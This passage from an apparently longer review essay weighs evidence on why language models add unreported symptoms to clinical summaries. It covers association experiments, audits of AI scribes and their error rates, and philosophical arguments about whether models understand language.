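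The researchers also tested unfamiliar combinations by dividing the photographs so that the pairs of objects in the test captions had never appeared together in training. The error rate rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent for one leading program and from 15.4 to 21.3 per cent for a simpler one. Another program's rate fell from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent, but its object detector had already been trained on the test photographs.

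After naming an absent object, a captioning program sometimes named a second absent object associated with it, such as a frisbee after a dog. Researchers blocked the program from naming absent objects and compared the new captions with the originals from the point where the error would have occurred. The remaining words differed 47.3 per cent of the time. If clinical summaries behave similarly, one added symptom may lead to another that usually accompanies it. A study that compares additions only with what the patient reported would miss this connection.

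*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers changed the associations by altering the training data so that pairs of objects appeared together more evenly, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains. For some pictures, the retrained programs no longer reported a surfboard, frisbee, beach umbrella or kite that earlier versions had added. They also correctly identified a horse that had been called a dog, although verbs such as "sitting" and "running" stayed the same. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples show that changing the associations can remove an error, but not how often it does.

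These captioning programs are much simpler than current language models, but a similar pattern appears in later systems that combine a language model with image input. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) scores captions by how often their objects appear together in other descriptions, and captions with invented objects tend to score higher. However, the score is a sum, so a caption can also score higher because it mentions more objects, even if they aren't more strongly associated.

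### Whether stronger associations cause more errors

It is hard to count how often a particular fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on text they had created. The text contained pairs of patterns that were identical except for a distinguishing part, and each pattern had its own correct ending. The researchers made one pattern in each pair more common than the other, at ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, and measured how often the model gave the common pattern's ending to the rare one.

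In one of their later tests, which uses ordinary language, a model learns five statements about events in Dubai and one about an event in Istanbul, each paired with the same question about where the event happened. If the model then answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

Zhang and colleagues found that the error rate grew with the logarithm of the ratio:

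R = α log(P / P₀)

P is how many times more common the frequent version is than the rare one. R is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer where it is correct. The constants α and P₀ come from fitting the results. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so if going from 2:1 to 4:1 added 6 percentage points, going from 50:1 to 100:1 would add another 6. The rise must eventually level off, because a model can't be wrong more than 100% of the time.

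This is good evidence about cause. The "words" in the main experiment were arbitrary tokens with no meaning, so medical knowledge, muffled audio or a badly designed form could not have produced the pattern. The researchers set the ratio themselves, and the errors changed with it. They also used the fitted relation to predict the errors of existing models they had trained further on made-up facts, and their predictions were off by an average of 8 per cent of the actual rate.

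The relation is harder to apply to a medical summary. In the invented example of 620 nausea notes with vomiting and 380 without, the ratio is only 1.6:1, lower than any that Zhang and colleagues tested. The ratio for the stock phrase "nausea and ..." might be much higher.

In the same experiments, errors also increased when the distinguishing part was short compared with the text around it. In one demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4o that the cat in Schrödinger's box (a physics thought experiment in which a cat may be alive or dead) was already dead, and asked how likely it was to be alive. The model answered 0 per cent when the question was short. When the researchers described the box at greater length, still with a dead cat, it answered 50 per cent, as in the famous version.

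A patient's "no vomiting" is also a very short part of a long conversation. Two words in two thousand would give a length ratio of about 1,000:1, ten times the highest in the experiments. If the relation found there applied directly to summaries, models would ignore denials nearly all the time, but they often record them correctly, as with "nausea without emesis". The comparison is loose, since the model hasn't seen most of a new consultation's text many times before. But it suggests that a relation found in small models recalling trained facts can't predict the error rate for summaries. Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, but their largest had 13 billion internal numbers, which is small by current standards.

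Studies of finished models have to rely on correlation. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined ChatGPT's answers to factual questions and found that its wrong answers tended to be better known than the correct ones or to appear more often alongside the subject of the question. The study also compared three predictors of accuracy: how well known the subject was, how well known the correct answer was, and how often the two appeared together. The last correlated most strongly with accuracy when the researchers controlled for the other two.

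The difference between being well known and being closely associated also mattered in newer models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both and one fact that ruled one of them out. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favoured the more famous name. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the rest.

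One possible reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more reliably. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the errors come from specific links, such as one between a person and a prize or an institution. Their experiment makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't prove the second. They had no access to the training data, so they couldn't count those links. For symptoms, their explanation would mean that a model adds "vomiting" because the word is linked with nausea, not because it is common in medical writing.

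### When the text says nothing

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a model one statement and asked whether a second followed from it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The researchers then kept the second statement but replaced the first with one that did not imply it, such as "George Bush resided in Texas."

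They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. Models were about twice as likely to say, wrongly, that a conclusion followed from the unrelated statement when they judged the conclusion true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. In a manual check, about one in ten of the swapped statements did support the conclusion, which could account for some of the effect but probably not a doubling.

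This test is closer to the vomiting example than one with a contradictory text would be. The opening statement doesn't settle the conclusion, just as a record of nausea doesn't settle whether the patient vomited, and the model fills in the answer from what it learned in training. Two of the three models, LLaMA and PaLM, had been trained only to predict text, so their errors can't come from later training that rewards guessing. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge changed little.

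McKenna and colleagues also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so the models could no longer recognise particular facts. The models made fewer errors overall, but they were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the opening statement used a rarer expression than the conclusion. General terms tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one (someone who sprints also runs), so word frequency is a useful shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The researchers estimated frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books, which is only a rough guide to the text the models were trained on.

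All three models are now old, and the test required a judgement rather than a summary. But it isolates the part of premise 2 that critics care about most. The models affirmed statements that the given text did not support, and did so more often when their learned associations already favoured those statements.

### When the text contradicts the expectation

If a model always followed its learned expectations, it would ignore any document that contradicted them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. Six models answered each question from memory, then again with a document containing an answer. Some documents gave the correct answer, and in others the researchers had changed it, for instance by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

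The models were far more likely to copy a wrong answer from the document than to keep their own wrong answer when the document was right. When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4 to 7 per cent of the time. They accepted the document's answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time and gave a third answer in the remaining cases. When the document was wrong and a model's own answer was right, the models adopted the document's answer 31 to 63 per cent of the time.

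One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer in the source was 30 mg, but GPT-4o had answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The learned expectation seems to have worked as a check on whether the document's figure was believable, though it failed to reject 45 mg.

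For every 10-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, its chance of using the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed the document more often when the instructions strictly required it to use only the document than when they invited it to use its own judgement.

Longer inputs had a different effect. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the correct one, Claude Opus used the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, down from 90. It gave the answer from its own memory slightly more often, 6.7 per cent of the time instead of 4.2, but answers that matched neither the document nor its memory rose from 5.7 to 15.5 per cent. A long chart may therefore produce more errors without producing many more from the model's memory. GPT-4o was less affected.

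These results count against a simple version of the critics' view, that the model completes the pattern regardless of what is in the record. When the document contained a clear statement, the models followed it in most cases. But *ClashEval* always put an answer in the document. A record that never mentions vomiting contains no answer for the model to copy, so the low rate of 4 to 7 per cent can't be applied to it.

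Hu and colleagues' newer experiments support the same conclusion. When the models had only the two scientists' names, they chose the wrong one in 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of cases. When the researchers added profiles of both scientists to the question, the error rate fell to between 0 and 3.4 per cent, and six of the eight combinations of model and thinking setting made no mistakes. Missing knowledge explains only part of the difference, because a model can know the facts and still not use them when it has to choose. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer separate questions about both scientists correctly in 61 per cent of the cases it got wrong.

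The same models did worse on everyday decisions in which a familiar association suggested the wrong action. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because that is the usual advice for a short distance, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini was wrong 3.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent.

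The difference is probably because the profiles state the deciding fact, while the car-wash question leaves the reader to infer it. A medical record can state a fact, as in "no vomiting", or imply it, as when a patient says that she felt sick but kept down a full breakfast and lunch. A model may be more likely to miss the implied fact. Hu and colleagues wrote their questions to provoke errors, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

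### What the clinical studies record

There is little clinical evidence on this question. The closest comes from a trial by Memon and colleagues, which covered 7,499 consultations by 100 clinicians, 43 of whom answered a survey. Of those who answered, 47 per cent had seen hallucinations in the notes, and a fifth of that group, about four people, saw them frequently. Sixteen per cent reported bias. Under that heading, the researchers say the software sometimes misjudged what a discussion meant and tended towards "particular diagnoses and their typical features". One clinician complained that it had jumped to conclusions.

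That is close to what association predicts, but it is an impression from a survey, not a count of errors. The hallucinations clinicians listed also fit several explanations. Undiscussed allergies, weight, blood pressure and smoking status are standard entries in a note, so the structure of the note may have prompted them. Clinicians also listed information about the care of an unrelated disease, which is hard to explain by association with anything the patient said.

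No clinical study seems to have sorted added symptoms by how strongly they are associated with the reported ones. Studies that count errors group them by type of mistake instead. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a hospital in Japan, divides 19 hallucinations into 12 errors of context, 6 fabrications, 1 false causal link and no errors of negation. Kim and colleagues also classify medical hallucinations by type. One example is an irregular pulse that a model wrongly added to a patient's emergency department findings. This would support the critics if an irregular pulse is typical of patients like this one, but the classification doesn't show whether it is. The same uncertainty applies to the scribe in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* that described a patient's mood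 as "euphoric" when it was not.

For added symptoms, the evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments outside medicine and a few cases like the fever. The experiments show that learned associations can cause additions of this kind. They also make association a reasonable first guess when a model working from a written record adds something closely associated with what the record contains. They don't show what share of the symptoms added to real notes have this cause.

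A study could test whether learned associations cause the additions by taking verified additions and measuring how much more common each one is in a large collection of notes when the reported symptoms are present. It would have to make the same comparison for symptoms the model could have added but didn't. Clinicians who hadn't seen the model's summary would also need to identify which unreported symptoms the record supported, so that good inferences didn't count as errors. The main obstacle is sample size. Williams and colleagues found one invented symptom in 100 emergency summaries, and at that rate it would take about 5,000 summaries to collect 50. The Australian trial recorded more than 5,000 consultations in 16 weeks.

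## How often clinical summaries contain things nobody reported

Researchers report rates of unsupported additions in medical notes from about 1.5 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Much of that spread arises because some teams divide by the number of sentences and others by the number of summaries, and because they disagree about whether a sensible inference is an error.

### Counting sentences and counting summaries

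Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe what they believe is the largest manual check of clinical notes written by language models. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly written by GPT-4 from mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence with the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained something the transcript did not support. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44 per cent) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

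They sorted the 191 sentences into four types:

| Type | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | An urgent referral to an emergency department that nobody mentioned |
| Negation | 56 | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who reported tiredness and feeling hot |
| Context | 33 | Mould and dust in the patient's home, recorded as a hazard at work |
| Causality | 20 | Chest pain "possibly stress related", when the doctor had not blamed stress |

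A summary that lists vomiting when the patient mentioned only nausea contains a fabrication. Most negation errors instead remove something the patient did report.

The reviewers also found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45 per cent of all the sentences in the transcripts. Each note had an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.4 additions, a ratio of nine to one. The percentages show a smaller gap, a little over two to one, because a transcript has far more sentences than a note. As the researchers stress, an addition was more likely to be major than an omission, but major omissions still outnumbered major additions by 286 to 84. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three other audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors.

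All of Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe, when they wrote the paper. Their 1.47 per cent is an average over very different set-ups. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, and those 25 notes alone contained 54 of the additions.

Williams and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 filled redacted gaps with invented text, counted how many of its summaries of emergency visits contained errors. Two emergency-medicine residents checked each of the 100 summaries against the doctor's original note. They found that 42 per cent added information that wasn't in the note, 47 per cent left information out, and only a third had no errors. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, adding information in 64 per cent of its summaries.

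The reviewers described 48 additions in their comments. Of these, 27 concerned next steps, such as follow-up appointments, medication or advice on when to come back. The researchers say this advice was often suitable, as if the model had taken it from a standard list for the patient's diagnosis. Pattern completion would produce this kind of advice. An emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 7 means potential for death, and the additions averaged 0.42. The invented stroke-related vertigo was a rare exception, with a score of 6.

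The two headline figures, 1.47 and 42 per cent, are much closer than they look. Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47 per cent chance of containing an addition, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 35 per cent

The true share is probably lower, because additions tend to occur together in the same notes. The 54 additions in the experiment with the list of facts appeared in at most 25 notes.

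The additions in the emergency summaries can also be converted to a share of sentences. The summaries had a median length of 235 words. Assuming 15 words to a sentence, 100 of them contain about 1,600 sentences, so 48 additions come to 3 per cent of sentences, or about 2 per cent without the 15 that filled redacted gaps. The two studies therefore differ by a factor of two or less, although their headline figures differ by a factor of nearly thirty. Both headline figures are accurate, so a company can truthfully advertise the low one even when a critic quotes the high one. For a doctor relying on a single summary, the share of summaries with additions is more useful than the share of sentences.

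### Scribes and hospital tools on the market

Both studies used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old. Newer evidence comes from commercial products, including AI scribes that Ontario tested before approving them for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 vendors that won approval. Nine produced notes with fabricated content. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

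Some of the fabrications were steps in treatment, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy. Others were statements about the patient, such as "no masses found" or a mention of anxiety. The anxiety is one of the few documented additions that resemble the "vomiting" added for the patient with nausea. The recordings mentioned mental health problems, and anxiety accompanies many of those. But the audit doesn't identify the problems, so it is hard to tell whether the software completed a familiar pattern or made an inference that a clinician might accept.

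"Nine of 20" is a count of vendors, each of which produced two notes and so had two chances to make an error. If all the products were equally prone to additions and the two notes were independent, about 26 per cent of notes would contain an addition. That estimate is rough because there were only 40 notes, and it may be too low. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the total score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still be approved.

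Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected to the audit, telling Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that hallucinations in scribes from 2024 were "not news" and that newer systems were better. This is a good reason not to treat the results as today's error rate. Doctors interviewed by JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, objected that the audit ignored the clinician's duty to review each note. Their objection concerns how many additions remain in the patient's record rather than how often the software writes them.

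More recent scribes still make errors. Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 per cent) contained a verified error. AI models did most of the checking. One model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 of its candidates went to two models with instructions to reject any they could reasonably argue against. A third model settled most disagreements. The 618 findings that remained represent roughly 265 distinct errors, because several findings often described the same mistake. A physician on the team upheld 20 of a sample of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

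The 31.3 per cent figure covers every kind of error. Only 29 per cent of the errors found were additions, while 33 per cent were wrong information and 23 per cent were omissions. The products had no patient record to draw on in the test, so they sometimes invented a name or sex that a hospital's system would have supplied. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8 per cent.

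Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) found a much higher count in a tool that summarises charts instead of conversations. They studied the tool, which is built into the record software of Epic, a large supplier of such systems, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into small factual units and flagged 11.79 per cent of 40,452 units as hallucinated. Each summary had about 60 units, so the detector flagged an average of about seven per summary, and at that rate almost every summary would contain at least one.

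That figure depends heavily on the detector. In a validation set of five summaries, its results differed from physicians' judgements on about 3 per cent of units. Assuming the same held for the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9 per cent if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 15 per cent if they were all missed errors. Chance also affects any count. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9 per cent of pairs, so an invented symptom could appear in one draft and not in the next.

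Results from a pilot at a Stanford hospital unit are more reassuring. According to TechTarget, 11 hospital physicians spent ten weeks with a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night, checked it against the notes and added citations. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the physicians used its text in 57 per cent of 384 discharges, and names missing details as the main concern. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes errors as rare. But detailed safety feedback covered only 100 summaries, and a summary could be judged safe despite containing a harmless invented symptom that would fail a check of every statement against the chart.

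### Notes written by people

People also put unsupported statements into notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians on their own team write notes from the transcripts and checked them the same way. Compared with one of the best AI set-ups, the clinicians' notes had slightly more additions and fewer omissions. This was a single experiment, and its notes seem to be included in the total of 450, so the 1.47 per cent isn't purely an AI rate.

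The team also claims that its best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The comparison favours the software. Asgari's team picked the best set-ups after trying many on much the same consultations, so some of their advantage may be luck or tuning to those conversations. Moramarco's reviewers may also have applied a different standard.

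Another company's comparison had the opposite result. Palm and colleagues (2025), whose results Fox and colleagues summarise, found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, but some of those hallucinations may not be errors. A doctor can see a patient limping and write it down although nobody mentions it, and a reviewer with only the recording would find no support for it. Doctors also misremember, and the published rate doesn't separate false memories from unspoken observations.

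In April 2026, the Annals of Internal Medicine published the largest comparison of AI scribes with people on the same cases. Reddy and colleagues gave five standard primary-care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. Fox and colleagues report that the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. But the raters did not count errors, so their scores can't be used to calculate how often notes included something nobody reported. The scoring scale, a modified version of PDQI-9, may also be unreliable. When two raters in an older study used PDQI-9 on the same 220 emergency notes, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Using 30 raters should average out some of that noise.

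In an NYU Langone study, ten resident physicians edited summaries of hospital stays written by a model or by physicians, and eight senior hospital doctors evaluated them (*Evaluating hospital course summarization*, 2025). According to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the model's summaries needed less editing but contained more errors. A summary can evidently be closer to what a doctor wants but less faithful to the chart.

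Most of this evidence favours the human notes, and the main exception is a small experiment by a company with a product to sell. The gap in additions is modest, though. If Palm's figures are right, AI notes were about one and a half times as likely as physicians' notes to contain an addition.

### What counts as an addition

The largest differences in reported rates come from how an error is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization* tested two automated checkers on the same notes. The average error rate was 35.2 per cent with a literal checker and 9.1 per cent with one that allowed reasonable inferences. The literal checker even flagged "lisinopril" when the patient had used the drug's brand name, Zestril. The other checker accepted claims supported by a direct mention or a synonym, as well as reasonable inferences and standard summary phrases.

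The literal rule correctly counts "vomiting" as an error for the patient with nausea, because nobody said it. It also correctly flags the "fever" that ChatGPT-4 added to the X-ray summary. But applying the rule means checking only what was stated, not what the record implies, so it gets "lisinopril" wrong for the same reason it gets these two right.

Under the rule that allows inference, "vomiting" should still be an error, because a careful clinician who hears about nausea would ask whether the patient has vomited, not assume it. But the instructions could allow a different answer. Under them, the checker should use "hallucinated" only as a last resort. It must always flag certain claims, including unmentioned drugs and tests, diagnoses that don't fit the symptoms, and anything that contradicts the transcript, but invented symptoms are not on the list. If the patient had denied vomiting,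 the checker would have to flag the claim as a contradiction. If nobody mentioned vomiting, the checker has to decide how reasonable the guess is.

A rule that excuses plausible inferences is more likely to excuse "fever", because chills often accompany a rising temperature and many clinicians would suspect a fever. Yet this is the addition that could make a doctor more likely to diagnose pneumonia. Such a rule will tend to excuse the symptoms that most often accompany the reported ones, and critics of language models base their argument on those additions.

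The generous rule also applies regardless of how the note presents a claim, so it could allow "patient reports fever" as readily as "possible fever". The literal rule is therefore nearly right for reported symptoms, once it accepts synonyms and paraphrases, while the generous rule is often better for diagnoses and plans. The overall rates of 35 and 9 per cent combine symptoms, diagnoses and plans, so neither is the rate of invented symptoms.

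The human annotators' average of 10.4 per cent doesn't settle the dispute either. The paper credits one doctor with checking the notes by hand, so the figure may largely reflect one person's view of which inferences are reasonable.

Fox and colleagues found that the standard for counting errors can matter even more. For about a fifth of their notes, they had the same model review the same possible errors twice, changing only its instructions. It confirmed 9.3 per cent of them under strict instructions, which told it to reject a possible error wherever it could, and 79 per cent under lenient ones. The share of these notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent.

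The strict standard probably misses real mistakes. Fox and colleagues included some rejected candidates in the samples they gave the two clinicians. The physician on the team judged all nine in one sample to be genuine errors, and the outside clinician said the same of all four in the other. But the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw, so they may have tended to agree that something was an error once it had been suggested. People who search for errors unaided seem to find fewer. Fox and colleagues cite a company study in which an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2 per cent.

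### How many of the additions are symptoms

Seven of these studies report how often additions or errors occur, or describe them by type, but only one, by Williams and colleagues, has a separate category for invented symptoms. The category contains one case, a summary that said a patient had "carotid tenderness", which is pain when someone presses on the main artery in the neck. A doctor would normally discover this by examining the patient, so it is arguably an invented examination finding instead. If it is classified that way, the study's count of invented symptoms is zero.

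The rate could also be higher. The 15 additions that filled redacted gaps are in a separate category, and at least one of them, "headache", is a symptom. Even if one case is the right count, a sample of 100 gives only an imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 5 per cent of summaries.

Asgari and colleagues provide a rough check, because they recorded where in the note each error appeared. They give the share of major errors in the symptoms section as 5.2 per cent, which yields a whole number of sentences only if it is a share of all 191 additions. That number is ten, so at most ten of the 450 notes, or about 2 per cent, could be affected. Some of the ten sentences may have denied a symptom or muddled its details instead of adding one. The figure also leaves out errors that the reviewers considered minor, which might well include an added "vomiting".

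Fox and colleagues group together 28 findings from 12 consultations about the details of symptoms, such as their timing, location or effect on sleep. The group includes both invented and altered details, and most concern a symptom the patient did have. The Japanese hospital study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, sorts its 19 additions by subject. Nearly half concern physical function, and the rest concern diseases, other conditions and mental function. The Auditor General of Ontario mentions anxiety but doesn't say how many scribes added it. The remaining two studies, of Epic's summariser and of the two rules for inference, give only overall rates.

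The best available estimate, which comes from an old model, is therefore that at most a few summaries in a hundred contain an invented symptom. That is low enough to count against the crudest version of the critics' view. Suppose that half of Williams's 100 summaries described a symptom that often occurs with another one the record never mentioned. If the model had added the second symptom as often as it accompanies the first in other patients' notes, at the hypothetical rate of 62 per cent used earlier for vomiting, it would have invented about 31 symptoms, but the reviewers recorded only one.

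The "half" in that calculation is a guess, because nobody has counted how many of the 100 records had such a gap. If only two or three did, one invented symptom would be a high rate.

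## What "understanding" is taken to mean

People use "understand" for different things, so even an exact count of added symptoms would not settle whether a model had understood its patients. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" and 49 per cent disagreed. The question didn't define that sense, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word.

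Premise 3 of the critics' argument, that a system which understood the case would not have added the symptom, has the same gap, because its truth depends on what understanding is. Understanding could be a connection between words and the world, a conscious experience, an ability to give the right answers, or an internal model of the situation that the words describe.

### Words and the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. Form is anything observable, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across by using e. They define understanding as working out i from e.

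A patient who tells a doctor "I've been feeling sick" intends to report nausea. The same words in a message to an employer may be an excuse for staying home. The listener has to combine what the words conventionally mean with a guess about what the speaker is trying to do. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing intent with fact, since speakers can be mistaken. A faithful summary reports what the patient meant to say, whether or not it was true.

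Bender and Koller's best-known argument concerns an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller gave a version of A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

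The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A language model's training contains only words.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from words alone, however many there are.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and does not understand.

Defenders of the models have replied to each premise. Against premise 1, some hold that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Nausea" would then get its meaning from its links to stomachs, food, medicines and vomiting, and a model could learn many of those links from text. Bender and Koller answer that this leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intentions to other people. They admit their definition is a working one, so a reader who prefers the other has no strong reason to accept the conclusion.

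Premise 2 is no longer true of most models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers train models further on people's ratings of their answers, and how many current models also take in images and sound. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and allow that other material could teach a model some meaning.

Bender and Koller also discuss summaries. People online often write "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) before a short version of a long post, and researchers had used the abbreviation to make models summarise. Bender and Koller accept that this cue might be enough to train a successful summariser. They leave open whether such a system has only learned how summaries relate to texts, without understanding the texts, or whether the cue counts as training on more than form.

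The usual reply to premise 3 is that a model can be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the name "Napoleon". People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because they belong to a community of speakers that goes back to people who did. Similarly, a model's word "nausea" might refer to nausea because many of the writers had felt or treated it. Critics respond that the connection requires a body or an intention to communicate, and that a model has neither.

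The octopus story also includes the prediction that a system trained on words will fail when a task is new and needs reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann point to models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year. Those models can't have been recycling old replies. Their success doesn't refute premise 3, because they had more than plain text to learn from and because mathematics doesn't require familiarity with physical objects such as coconuts. But it makes it hard to treat GPT-2's useless advice about the bear as typical of language models.

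Bender and Koller consider the possibility that systems trained only on separate text in two languages could translate as well as systems trained on translations. This would seem to contradict their view, but they say it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If success can be explained that way, critics can't treat failure as strong evidence that a model lacks understanding either, because a model that adds "vomiting" to a summary and one that leaves it out are equally cut off from the world.

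A system doesn't need a connection to the world to avoid adding a symptom the patient never reported. The octopus could notice that no word for vomiting had passed along the cable. A program that copied the patient's sentences into the note would never add a symptom, but nobody would say it understood her.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others ("stochastic" means governed by chance). In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) described it to clinicians as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms from its vast training data", without reference to meaning. She asked them to imagine being shut in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but no books containing pictures or text in another language. The only ways she could see to learn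 Thai there relied on outside information, such as recognising a translation of a familiar book.

The parrot image combines the claim that a model's words have no connection to the world with the claim that the model produces text by joining up fragments it has seen. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could make no errors, copy nothing, and still have no connection to the world. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think the claim that models only parrot statistical patterns needs more nuance, and Keller and Eisenmann cite several studies in which models generalised beyond their training data. Models also memorise and repeat passages, so the image fits some of their output.

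Bender's account of the reader is more useful for medical notes. She argues that a model's text seems to make sense because people make sense of it. A doctor who reads "fever" in a summary assumes that somebody measured or reported one, as they would have if a colleague had written the note. If nobody did, the doctor has read an observation into the text, much as A read enthusiasm into the octopus's reply about her catapult.

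In her practical advice to the clinicians, she rated possible uses by whether a clinician could verify the text's accuracy, deal with any bias in it and find time to do both. She gave summaries of patient visits question marks for accuracy and bias and a cross for time. She gave discharge summaries ticks for accuracy and bias and a question mark for time. Someone who thinks that models understand a great deal could accept all of these ratings.

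### Conscious understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room. People pass in messages in Chinese, and the man follows a rule book to work out which Chinese characters to pass back. His replies are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese. Searle argues that he doesn't, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either.

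A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rules and records, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say this assumes what Searle needs to prove, because the memorised rules might amount to a second set of abilities that the man can't consult. The two sides disagree partly about whether the man would have to be aware of any such understanding.

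*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks whether a philosophers' zombie, a being that differs from a human only in having no conscious experience, understands anything. The answer depends on whether understanding is defined as requiring consciousness. The paper argues that AI researchers often conflate the definition that requires it with the one that doesn't.

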